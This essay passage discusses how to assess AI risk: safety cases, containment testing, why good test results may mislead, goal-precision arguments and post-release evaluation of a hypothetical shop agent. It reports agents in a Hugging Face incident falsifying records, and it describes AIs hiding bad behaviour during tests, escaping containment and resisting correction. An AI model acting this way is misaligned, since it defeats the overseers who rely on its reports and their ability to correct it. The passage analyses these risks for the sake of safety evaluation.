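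There are strong reasons to act before a model is released. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, so a safety case written for that model's release would have come too late.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It also thought that frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and it had teams of its strongest models try to escape their containment. Failed attempts would be better evidence that the containment works than a list of escape routes the designers thought of, but only for the models that tried, since the next model may be better at escaping. OpenAI writes the safety cases for its own models, so outsiders would need to see the arguments and evidence to check them.

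### Whether numbers give false confidence

One objection is that precise figures make an assessment look more reliable than it is. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares AI with cars. Crash tests give a fairly good idea of what happens in a real crash, and if the manufacturer misses something, the usual result is a few accidents and a recall. The essay gives reasons why good test results may be much less reassuring for an AI.

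An AI that behaves well in tests may have learned to hide its bad behaviour, or may behave well only while people can switch it off. No test can safely reproduce a situation in which the AI really could take control. Results for today's systems also may not apply to much more capable ones.

Another concern in the essay was that researchers had hardly any deceptive AI systems to study, like doctors who could study only mice. That problem has eased because the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records without anyone training them to.

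Stating the conditions of a test helps prevent misreadings, such as taking 29.2% to be Astra's attack rate in everyday use. But it doesn't help if the AI deliberately behaves better during the test, because the figure is then wrong even for the stated conditions. Dropping the estimate wouldn't solve this, since anyone who releases the system without one is still assuming that the risk is low. A better response is to rely on test results only for harms that people could notice and repair, and to guard against other harms by limiting the system's effects.

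### Whether capable systems need more precise prediction

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that the more capable an AI system is, the more accurately developers must predict its goal, and so the more evidence they need. Training rarely gives an AI exactly the goal its developers wanted. A weak system with a slightly wrong goal may still do mostly useful things, but a stronger one pursues that goal far enough for the difference to matter.

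A made-up formula shows how this could work. Suppose the agent's work is worth s − es² to the shop, where s is how much the agent can achieve and e is how far its goal differs from the shop's.

| What the agent can achieve (s) | Value if e = 0.01 | Value if e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 1,000 | −9,000 | 0 |

At s = 10, the two agents are almost equally useful, and the shop would have trouble telling them apart. At s = 1,000, one breaks even and the other does enormous damage. An agent that can achieve ten times as much needs a goal ten times as accurate to break even. The numbers depend on the formula, but the required accuracy rises whenever the damage grows faster than the benefit.

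However, what an agent can achieve depends on its permissions as well as its intelligence, and the £200 limit applies however intelligent the agent is. The article also concedes that systems that let people correct them give developers several attempts at predicting the right goal. Both replies become weaker as systems get better at evading limits and resisting correction. The argument therefore supports demanding more evidence for more capable systems, but it doesn't prove that sufficient evidence will eventually be impossible to get.

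### Evaluation that continues after release

Another objection comes from public health, where researchers would consider a list of an AI system's outputs incomplete. The UK's Medical Research Council has a framework for evaluating what it calls complex interventions, such as a tobacco ban or a new school curriculum. These have many interacting parts and work by changing what people do, so their effects depend on where and how they are introduced. On this view, AI systems that millions of people talk to are also complex interventions, so developers should state in advance how they expect a system to change people's behaviour, involve the people it affects, and keep measuring and revising after release.

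This approach can reveal effects that don't appear in any single output. Suppose the shop randomly assigns 5,000 customers with complaints to the agent and 5,000 to human staff. Within three months, 60% of the customers who dealt with staff buy something again, compared with 57% of those who dealt with the agent. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The agent is driving customers away from the shop, even if it refused no more valid claims than the staff did and all its replies looked fine to a grader.

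The shop could then change the agent's tone and repeat the comparison. Public health authorities can likewise revise a campaign that isn't working, because the harm builds up slowly and they can stop. The shop can't correct a leak of its customer database this way, so it has to limit the agent's access before the first customer writes in.
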